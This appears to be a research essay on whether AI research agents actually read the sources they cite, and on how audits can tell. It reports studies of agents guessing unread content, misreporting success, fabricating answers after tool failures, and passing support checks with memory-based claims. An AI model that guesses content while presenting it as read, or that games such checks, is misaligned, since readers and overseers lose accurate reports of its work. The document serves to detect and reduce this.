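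The team's explanation is information overload, in which a model confuses facts from many sources. Another possible explanation is that an agent that finds more pages reads a smaller share of them and guesses more. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the evaluation fetches every cited page itself and doesn't use a record of which pages the agent opened.

The scores also depend on how much of each page the judge was given. The relevance judge received at most 5,000 characters. The paper gives no limit for the fact judge, though in its outline of the procedure both judges receive the same stored page text. Based on the papers in *ScholarCatalyst*, 5,000 characters would cover about 17% of the body of a typical paper.

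If the same limit applied to the factual check, a result that an agent had correctly read near the end of a paper would count as a failure, because the judge scores a fact as unsupported when it is absent from the text. An agent that took everything from abstracts would then score better than one that read to the end.

When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. This probably lowers the scores too, because some of the failures may be sentences that the citation wasn't meant to cover.

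### Errors that audits already find

With scores this low, it may seem odd to worry about guesses that pass. Audits already find a great many errors:

| Audit | Systems | Citations that the page supports |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Four research agents | 78–90% |
| Li and colleagues | Two research agents | 73–79% |
| Li and colleagues | Four models with search tools | 31–74% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Several search engines and research agents | 40–80% |
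| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading closed models | 39–77% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Three open-source models | 24–51% |

This objection is fair, because a user who learns that the cited pages support only half of a model's claims has enough reason to check them all, whatever caused the failures. For these systems, visible errors were probably a bigger practical problem than hidden guesses. If many of the failures were wrong guesses, the check also exposed some of the guessing.

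However, a low score doesn't show how much an agent guesses, because careless reading, a wrong link attached to a true statement, or the audit itself can also lower it. Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 90% in Du and colleagues' test, but Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that the sources it listed failed to support 97.5% of its statements. The questions, the measures and perhaps the version of the product differed, but such a wide gap suggests that the score depends heavily on the audit method.

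Zhang measured how much failed downloads can inflate an audit's count of unsupported claims. He took 6,156 pairs of claims and web pages from a collection of expert-checked answers and had a language model compare each claim with the passage saved in 2023 and with the current page. When he treated every reply with HTTP status code 200 as the real page, 21.9% of the pages that had once supported their claim no longer seemed to. When he excluded replies without usable content, the figure fell to 5.8%.

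### What a pass and a fail reveal

When a claim passes a check against its source, that is only weak evidence that the agent read the source. Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of a result given its cause into the chance of the cause given the result, shows how weak. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims with citations, guessing 30% of them and reading the sources for the rest. Its guesses are right 80% of the time, and the claims it bases on reading are right 95% of the time, since even careful readers make mistakes. The evaluator has the full text and judges every claim correctly.

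| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Read | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

The chance that a correct claim is a guess is

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.905 = 0.27

and the chance that a wrong claim is a guess is

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.095 = 0.63

Before the check, any claim had a 30% chance of being a guess. If the claim passes, that chance falls only to 27%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about whether the agent read the source. If it fails, the chance rises to 63%. That is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that the agent guessed, because more than a third of the wrong claims are misreadings.

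If the agent's developers corrected all 95 wrong claims, the report would have no errors but would still contain 240 of its 300 guesses. It would look as if the agent had read every source. A developer who trained an agent by rewarding supported claims would reward each of the 240 correct guesses as much as each correct claim the agent based on reading.

### How many claims an auditor has to check

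Guessing raises the agent's overall error rate from 5%, the rate if it had read everything, to 9.5%. In a check of 20 claims, that is an average of about two errors instead of one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A standard formula gives the number of claims needed to tell the two rates apart. Let p₀ be the error rate of the agent that reads everything and p₁ the error rate of the one that guesses. Then

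n = [ (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rate that is too high. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of noticing the guesser. With 0.05 and 0.095, n is about 180. The answer depends heavily on how good the guesses are:

| Guesses that are right | Overall error rate | Chance that a correct claim is a guess | Chance that a wrong claim is a guess | Claims to check |
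|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.5% | 18% | 81% | about 26 |
| 80% | 9.5% | 27% | 63% | about 180 |
| 90% | 6.5% | 29% | 46% | about 1,420 |
| 95% | 5.0% | 30% | 30% | no number is enough |

A reader can catch an agent that guesses badly by checking a few pages of its report. But good guesses take much more checking to detect. In Li and colleagues' test, reports by OpenAI's research agent contained 88 cited statements on average. A reader would have to check every cited statement in two such reports to have a good chance of noticing an agent whose guesses are right 80% of the time.

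These figures are for a judge that makes no errors. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their automated judge with human annotators on 100 claims and found a correlation of only 0.62. If a judge misjudges 10% of correct claims and 10% of wrong ones, the number needed rises from 180 to about 610.

The figures also assume the auditor knows that the model would be wrong 5% of the time if it read everything. In practice, nobody knows this rate for a particular model. The auditor could estimate it from a second agent that is known to have read its sources, but that comparison takes about 410 claims from each agent.

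A large benchmark can reach such numbers. Onweller and colleagues evaluated 2,159 links for GPT-5.4 alone. But even a precise error rate doesn't show whether the errors came from guessing or misreading. An agent that guesses nothing and misreads 9.5% of its claims has the same error rate as the one in the example. So does an agent that guesses 90% of its claims and reads sources for the rest, if 90% of its guesses and 95% of its readings are right.

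### Whether better models make the errors negligible

Better models may well make fewer errors, and they could solve the problem if they detect and report missing sources instead of guessing without disclosing it. Training has already made some models more likely to do this, though the results for missing charts showed that progress has been uneven.

Greater ability alone doesn't seem to make models more honest. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed success in 34% of responses without special instructions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, did so in 6%. Newer models weren't always better in Onweller and colleagues' test either, where Claude Opus 4.6 had less factual support than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 had less than GPT-5.2. These four models are older than Sonnet 5, so the result may not hold for current models.

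If models guess more accurately but don't disclose their guesses more often, they move down the table above. Their errors become rarer and occur mostly on surprising results, and the guesses become harder to detect. An agent could improve its score by reading less. For example, in the psychology papers where 96% of results supported the first hypothesis, a program that always reported support would be right slightly more often than an agent that read every paper with 95% accuracy.

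Correcting dead links has already created a similar problem. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works, and let them correct their own answers. For GPT-5.1, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. This helps users, but the tool confirms only that a page exists. With fewer dead links, readers have less warning that an agent may not have used its sources.

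### Whether a correct guess does any harm

When a model's guess is true and the source supports it, the reader sometimes loses very little. A good guess serves a reader who only wants the most likely answer, and a reader who checks the paper before acting on the claim will find the supporting passage there.

The trouble is that a citation also affects how sure the reader becomes. Suppose a reader is 80% sure, from general knowledge, that tarvolin helped hard-to-treat patients less than others. The agent reports exactly that and cites the trial. The reader assumes that the agent read the paper and that its readings are 95% reliable, whichever way the result went. In the form that uses odds, Bayes' rule is

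new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the claim is true) / (chance of this report if it is false)

The old odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The new odds are 4 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 76 to 1, so the reader is now 98.7% sure.

But if the agent stopped at the paywall and guessed from the same general knowledge, it would have written the same sentence whatever the paper reported. Both chances in the formula are then 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the reader should still be 80% sure. A reader who becomes more sure is making the error of false confirmation, which is counting the same knowledge twice, once as a starting belief and once as the finding of a trial.

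In four out of five such cases, the claim is true and the reader becomes more confident in it. But the reader thinks the risk of error is about 1 in 77 when it is still 1 in 5. Asking more agents can make this worse. If three agents make the same guess and the reader mistakes them for three independent readings, the reader's odds that the claim is true rise to more than 27,000 to 1 without any new evidence.

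A reader who knew that the agent guesses 30% of its claims, and always guesses the expected result, could correct for this guessing. The agent would make this report with probability 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 = 0.965 if the claim is true and 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.335 if it is false, so the reader should be 92% sure that the claim is true. Undisclosed guesses also make the agent's honest work less useful, because the reader has to discount every claim, including the 70% for which the agent did read the source.

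Reading sources can also change what an agent writes. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* gave two models the full text of the documents their reports had cited and asked them to revise the reports without searching again. Scores on criteria written by experts rose by 4.1 points for Luna and 9.7 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when the models revised without the documents.

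The researchers also had both models write new reports from the full documents, with instructions to match each conclusion to the evidence. The share of main conclusions that materially overstated the evidence fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Giving the models only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. A language model scored these conclusions on a five-point scale. In a sample of 73, its score was within one point of a human annotator's 93% of the time.

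A yes-or-no check of whether a source supports a claim can miss this kind of overstatement. An agent that has seen only a snippet can write a conclusion that the page appears to support but that leaves out a condition, stated further down, that the result depends on.

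## Tests that show whether a source was read, and how a report can disclose inference

The finished claim and the page it cites are not enough to show whether an agent read the source or guessed correctly. An evaluator can also compare the claim with the text the agent received, change that text, withhold it, or ask the agent for something that only the full paper contains. Some of these tests show whether the agent had access to the text and others show whether it used the text, so an agent can pass one and fail another.

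### Comparing a claim with what the agent received

Hirsch and colleagues test each sentence against the inputs of the component that wrote it. The orchestrator that assembles a report may have received only notes, so its sentences have to match those. A language model, GPT-5 mini, answers up to four questions and stops at the first "no".

| Question, in order | Error if the answer is no | Example |
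|---|---|---|
| Do the inputs fully support the sentence? | Hallucination | The notes cover only the tarvolin abstract, and the report says that about 15% dropped out |
| Do they still support it without the passages that carry no citation? | Uncited input reliance | The notes give 15% but no source for it |
| Does the sentence carry a citation? | Uncited output | The notes cite the trial for the 15%, and the report drops the citation |
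| Do the passages with the sentence's own citations support it? | Insufficient citations | The notes cite the trial for the 15%, and the report cites only a review |

The first question detects guesses that happen to be correct. Nothing in the abstract supports "about 15% dropped out", so the sentence counts as a hallucination even though the full paper would confirm it.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. They also traced each faulty sentence in the final reports to the component where the error began.

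| System | Orchestrator's sentences with an error | Final-report errors that began at the orchestrator | Final-report errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 30.9% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 16.8% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 92.5% | 100% | 95% |

Most of AI-Q's errors were citation mistakes, such as losing a reference that the notes had supplied. About 31% of the orchestrator's faulty sentences, or roughly 10% of all its sampled sentences, made claims that its inputs didn't fully support. These include misreadings and partly supported claims, so neither figure is a rate of guessing. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

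The automated verdicts are useful in aggregate but unreliable individually. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, they matched the human verdict 76% of the time (kappa 0.62). Two people judging the same sentences independently reached a kappa of 0.71, so the task is hard for people too.

Tracing can miss a correct guess that sampling individual components would catch, because it starts only from sentences that fail an ordinary support check against the documents in the system's log. Suppose one component downloaded the full tarvolin paper but passed on notes without the dropout rate, and the orchestrator guessed the rate correctly. The logged paper supports the guess, so the sentence passes the check and tracing doesn't start.

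The comparison also needs a record of the text received, because a list of opened addresses can be misleading. Zhang requested made-up addresses from websites, and 13.1% of the sites that replied marked the reply as successful. In *ScholarCatalyst*, an agent could ask for one section of a paper, such as the methods, but the tool returned the abstract if it found no matching heading. Someone checking a log that recorded only the request would think the agent had read the methods.

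Even a perfect record establishes only access, so an agent that had the whole paper but ignored it would pass.

### Altering the source

An evaluator can test whether an agent used a paper's full text by changing a result that the abstract doesn't mention. Suppose the full tarvolin paper reports a smaller benefit in patients whom earlier drugs had failed, and the evaluator edits it to report a larger one. An agent that uses the full text will report the larger benefit, while one that guesses will probably report a smaller one.

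This test is good at detecting accurate guesses, which a support check is worst at. Take again an agent that guesses 30% of its claims and misreads 5% of the rest, and suppose that each claim has only two possible versions. On an altered paper, a guess is wrong whenever it would have been right about the original. If 80% of guesses match the original, the share of claims that contradict the altered text is

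0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.275

compared with 0.05 for an agent that reads everything. The sample-size formula used earlier for the support check then gives these numbers:

| Guesses that match the original paper | Claims to check with original papers | Claims to check with altered papers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 26 | about 26 |
| 80% | about 180 | about 11 |
| 90% | about 1,420 | about 9 |
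| 95% | no number is enough | about 8 |

The formula is rough for samples this small, but altered papers clearly reverse the earlier pattern, because better guesses become easier to detect.

#### Whether models report surprising text

The test works only if a model that reads an unexpected result repeats it, and models usually do. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in MedEvidence questions and trial reports with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models mostly reached the same conclusions as they had for the real treatment. Even when prompted to be sceptical, they increased their share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. This is alarming for medical advice, but it supports using the test, since a model that accepts a trial of a toxic dose of cocaine should also accept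 an odd subgroup result.

Small models also tend to trust a tool over their own memory. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) gave models with 7 to 9 billion weights a false answer from a tool to questions the models had already answered correctly. The four models tuned to follow instructions kept their correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. Because models do sometimes keep their answer, an agent that reports the original result may have read the altered text and rejected it.

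A research agent might also reject an altered paper because it looks unreliable. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted false documents in research tasks and measured how often the reports endorsed the documents' conclusions. This depended on how authoritative the source seemed, how it presented the material and when the agent received it during the run, while its rank in the search results had little influence. An evaluator should therefore change the finding but keep the journal, authors and style the same.

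#### How often models ignore the text

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the model the question again. Across five sizes of one model family and a second family for comparison, 1.2% to 15.7% of citable claims came from the model's memory. When they used the most cautious choice of false fact on two models, the rates were 4.6% and 8.5%. Within a family, larger models relied on memory more.

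They also found that the standard support check did no better than chance at distinguishing claims based on the passages from claims based on memory. A model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so its claims pass the check whether or not it used the passages. This is the clearest direct evidence that a support check can't detect unused sources.

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, combined altered values with a log of tool calls. In 750 tasks, a tool returned a value that contradicted what a model probably remembered, such as an unexpected share price. Excluding two older Llama models, 17 models ignored the returned value in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks and failed to call the tool in 12% to 29%. A wrong final answer looks the same in both cases, so only the log can distinguish them. If research agents behave similarly, skipping the source is a bigger problem than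 reading and ignoring it.

None of these experiments reversed a finding in the body of a paper, kept it out of the abstract and counted which version a research agent reported. That test would be harder to run than one with short passages, because the evaluator has to change every mention of the result and keep the agent away from reviews and press releases that report the original. Producing the altered papers seems feasible, since *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used about two minutes of a language model's time to make each paper unsound. As its title says, the automatic reviewers missed the flaws, so the test should alter a fact that the agent has to report rather than add a flaw that it has to notice.

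#### Removing text instead of changing it

A simpler method is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses this method to measure a source's influence separately from citation accuracy. If the answer stays the same, the source may have been unnecessary, or another source may have contained the same fact.

*Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) gave a model different amounts of one paper. The model wrote essentially the same content whether it received the title and abstract or the full paper. With only the title, it described a different paper from the same batch. This is one example from an older system, but it illustrates how an agent can receive a full text and still write from the abstract.

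### Withholding the source

Another test is to make a page unavailable and count how often the agent discloses this in its report. This measures disclosure but provides little evidence about whether the agent reads the pages it can open.

In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built an artificial web with paywalls, dead links, login pages and other barriers. Each of its 225 requests came in three versions: the requested page was open, the page was blocked but a legitimate copy or another version of it existed elsewhere, or the page was blocked and had no legitimate substitute. An agent that always answers fails the third version, and one that always gives up fails the first two.

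Every document except exact copies contained a different answer. For tarvolin, the journal article might report 61 dropouts, a preprint 58 and a similarly titled trial 83. An agent that reports 83 has used the wrong trial, and one that reports 70 has used none of the three documents. If only the preprint is available, the agent may use its figure but must say it comes from another version.

When nothing legitimate was available, the 13 models reported the problem honestly 58% of the time on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 88% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 78% and MiniMax 3.1 Flash in 19%. To count as honest, an agent had to give no answer, identify the barrier correctly and break no access rules. A refusal with the wrong explanation therefore failed, so the remaining 42% were not all invented answers.

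The model that was better at finding copies was less likely to report honestly when it failed to find one. Qwen3.8-27B recovered the answer in 46% of the cases where a legitimate source existed, compared with 11% for the older and smaller Qwen3-8B, but its honest reporting rate was 54%, compared with 62% for Qwen3-8B.

The most realistic version of this test for research agents would return a normal page that contains only the abstract. An obvious error message makes the test too easy, as earlier experiments with broken tools showed. In 91% of the runs where Kaynar and colleagues sabotaged a tool, the agent repeated the failed call at most once. They call this "silent ingestion" because the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it. More than a quarter of the sabotaged runs ended in a fabricated answer.

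### Asking for quotations and details

An evaluator can require an exact quotation and its location for every claim, then have software search the source for those words. A match shows that the agent had access to the sentence, which may have come from the abstract, a search snippet or another paper that quotes it. An agent with a "find" command can also write the claim first and look for a matching sentence afterwards.

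A genuine quotation may support only part of the claim it is cited for. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models back medical claims with quotations, then judged the claims whose quotations had passed an exact-match check. Under a strict standard, the quotations supported 36% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims, 79% of GPT-5 mini's and 62% of GPT-5.4 mini's. Under a lenient standard, they supported 87% to nearly 100%. GPT-5.4 mini's strict rate was 77% for claims of under 25 words but 52% for claims of 35 words or more, presumably because long claims contain more details than the quotations cover.

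Software should do the matching, because a language model may report a match that isn't there. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) had models check whether cited pages supported statements in legal texts. When the models wrongly accepted a page, about two-thirds of the time they claimed that it "expressly states" the point, or used similar words. In 92% of the hard cases where the legal text quoted its source directly and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the page, the quoted words were missing from that page.

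Questions about details that the abstract leaves out, like those in LitQA2, have similar limits. The tarvolin abstract doesn't mention that nine patients had their dose halved, but an agent with access to the paper can search for "dose", read one sentence and answer correctly. If the agent can reopen the paper after writing its report, a correct answer doesn't show that it had read that sentence before writing.

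Recording quotations during the research avoids the last problem. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores an exact quotation, the page's address and the search task each time it extracts a finding. No language model rewrites these records before the report-writing stage, and the system logs access barriers separately. Such a record is good evidence that the agent accessed the quoted passage, but it doesn't show that the corresponding sentence in the final report depends on that passage.

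### One claim in every test

The table puts the three agents that earlier wrote "about 15% dropped out" through each test.

| Test | What it establishes | Read the paper | Guessed at the paywall | Had the paper but ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the claim against the full paper | Support | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Check it against the text received | Access | Passes | Fails | Passes |
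| Change 61 dropouts to 124 in the full text | Use | Writes 31% | Writes 15% | Writes 15% |
| Return only the abstract | Disclosure | May admit the gap or guess | Writes 15% | Probably writes 15% |
| Ask for the sentence with the figure | Access to one passage | Supplies it | Fails, unless another page quotes it | Can look it up |
| Ask how many patients had their dose halved | Access to one passage | Nine | Can only guess | Can look it up |

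Only the altered-paper test reliably distinguishes the agent that read the dropout rate from the one that ignored it. The test requires control over the pages the agent receives, so developers can run it before they release an agent, but a reader can't run it on a finished report. A reader has to rely on the support check, the quotations and whatever the report discloses.

### Three ways to write the same sentence

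A report can mark each claim as read in the full text, read only in the abstract, or inferred. The marking changes what the sentence may say:

| Basis | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Full text | Of the 400 participants, 61 (15%) dropped out, according to the paper's results section. |
| Abstract only | The abstract gives the number of participants as 400 but doesn't say how many dropped out; the full text was unavailable. |
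| Inferred | About 15% of participants may have dropped out; this is an estimate from similar trials, not a figure from the paper. |

Each claim needs its own label, since one paper can supply claims of all three kinds. The label "read in full" may also be wrong if an agent's tool cut the paper short without warning. Naming the section that contains the claim is safer, and a reader can check it.

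The abstract-only label warns readers that the paper's discussion may state the result less strongly. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion.

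Relying on abstracts can be sensible if the report discloses it. *Affinage* (2026) presents a system that summarises what genes do, and states that the system reads only abstracts. Its developers tried full texts for 100 genes but could retrieve only about 46% of the cited papers. Using the full texts produced 16.2% more findings at about 15 times the cost of reading abstracts. A language model comparing the resulting summaries preferred the full-text version 20 times and the abstract version 24 times, with 33 ties. The full-text version might have done better if more of the papers had been available.

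### Whether models can label their claims

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers by requiring the model to write one line before answering that stated whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". The instruction listed what counts as a failure. On 688 test items, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the tool's result without naming a failure option left the rate at 6.5%. In the CrewAI framework, the required line cut the rate from 28.3% to 6.1%.

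Between 99.7% and 99.9% of the responses marked "FAILED" were honest reports. Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly, and the experiment doesn't show how often models would reject good data. It does show that models can report failure when the instructions include a way to do so.

Liu and colleagues' test partly covers that gap. They added access rules and a reporting checklist to the prompt for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model's rate of honest reporting rose from 68% to 83%, and its success at finding legitimate sources rose from 52% to 63%, so it wasn't just refusing more often.

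Labelling a claim as inferred is probably harder than reporting a missing page, because an agent that has part of the source may be unable to tell where its sentence came from. Abbas and colleagues compared ten automatic methods for separating claims based on memory from claims based on the supplied text. The best method compared the model's word probabilities with and without that text, but it wasn't accurate enough to act on because it measured the information stored in the model rather than which information the model had used.

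The wording of a claim doesn't show whether the source was read, either. In Soni's test, the small model GLM-4-9B never called a tool when it needed one, yet it sometimes wrote "Per", followed by the tool's name and a plausible value. The models that described missing images used similarly confident wording. A numerical confidence rating may add little, because the models' ratings in SciPredict didn't identify their better predictions.

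Training can improve source labels. *GenProve* (2026) trained a model to name the source document and sentence for each statement, and how the statement relates to that sentence. The model labelled sources more accurately than the models it was compared with. The scoring compares these labels with reference answers, though, so a model could guess a statement, find the right sentence afterwards and still score well.

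It would be safer to leave fewer decisions to the model. Software can record whether the full text arrived and check whether a quotation appears in it. A claim would then count as inferred unless the agent could supply a supporting passage. A comparison like Hirsch and colleagues' could find most claims that lack support, but at 76% agreement with people it would also mislabel many.

### What labels cost the reader

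Even imperfect labels are useful. If the agent that guesses 300 of its 1,000 claims labels 270 of those guesses as inferred, and wrongly labels 14 of the claims it read, then 30 of the 716 unlabelled claims, or 4%, are guesses. In the earlier example, a reader who was 80% sure that tarvolin helped hard-to-treat patients less could become only 92% sure after a report without labels confirmed it. With these labels, an unlabelled claim would justify being about 98% sure. If the agent labelled only half its guesses, the figure would be about 95%.

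Labeling the basis of every statement would clutter the report. A report with 88 cited statements would need 88 labels, and readers would probably soon stop noticing them. The report can instead state the most common basis once, at the start, and mark only the exceptions. If the agent read nearly everything in full, it marks the few claims it took from abstracts and the ones it guessed. If it had only abstracts, one sentence at the start covers most of the report. Inferences need a mark in either case, preferably in words within the sentence, because a symbol or footnote disappears when someone copies the text.

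A little evidence suggests that people want this kind of openness. Varlamov and colleagues had two annotators choose the best response in 100 cases where a model's memory and its tool might conflict. The annotators generally preferred a response that stated the disagreement to one that used one answer without mentioning the other. When both the memory and the tool were wrong, they preferred an explanation of the uncertainty to a bare refusal. The experiment didn't test whether people still read such statements when a long report contains dozens of them.

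An agent can also reduce the number of labels by leaving out weak claims. Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, and the report's quality score stayed the same. Both figures have standard errors of more than three points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Leaving out a guess about a detail such as tarvolin's dropout rate does little harm unless the reader asked for it, in which case a labelled estimate is more helpful than no answer.
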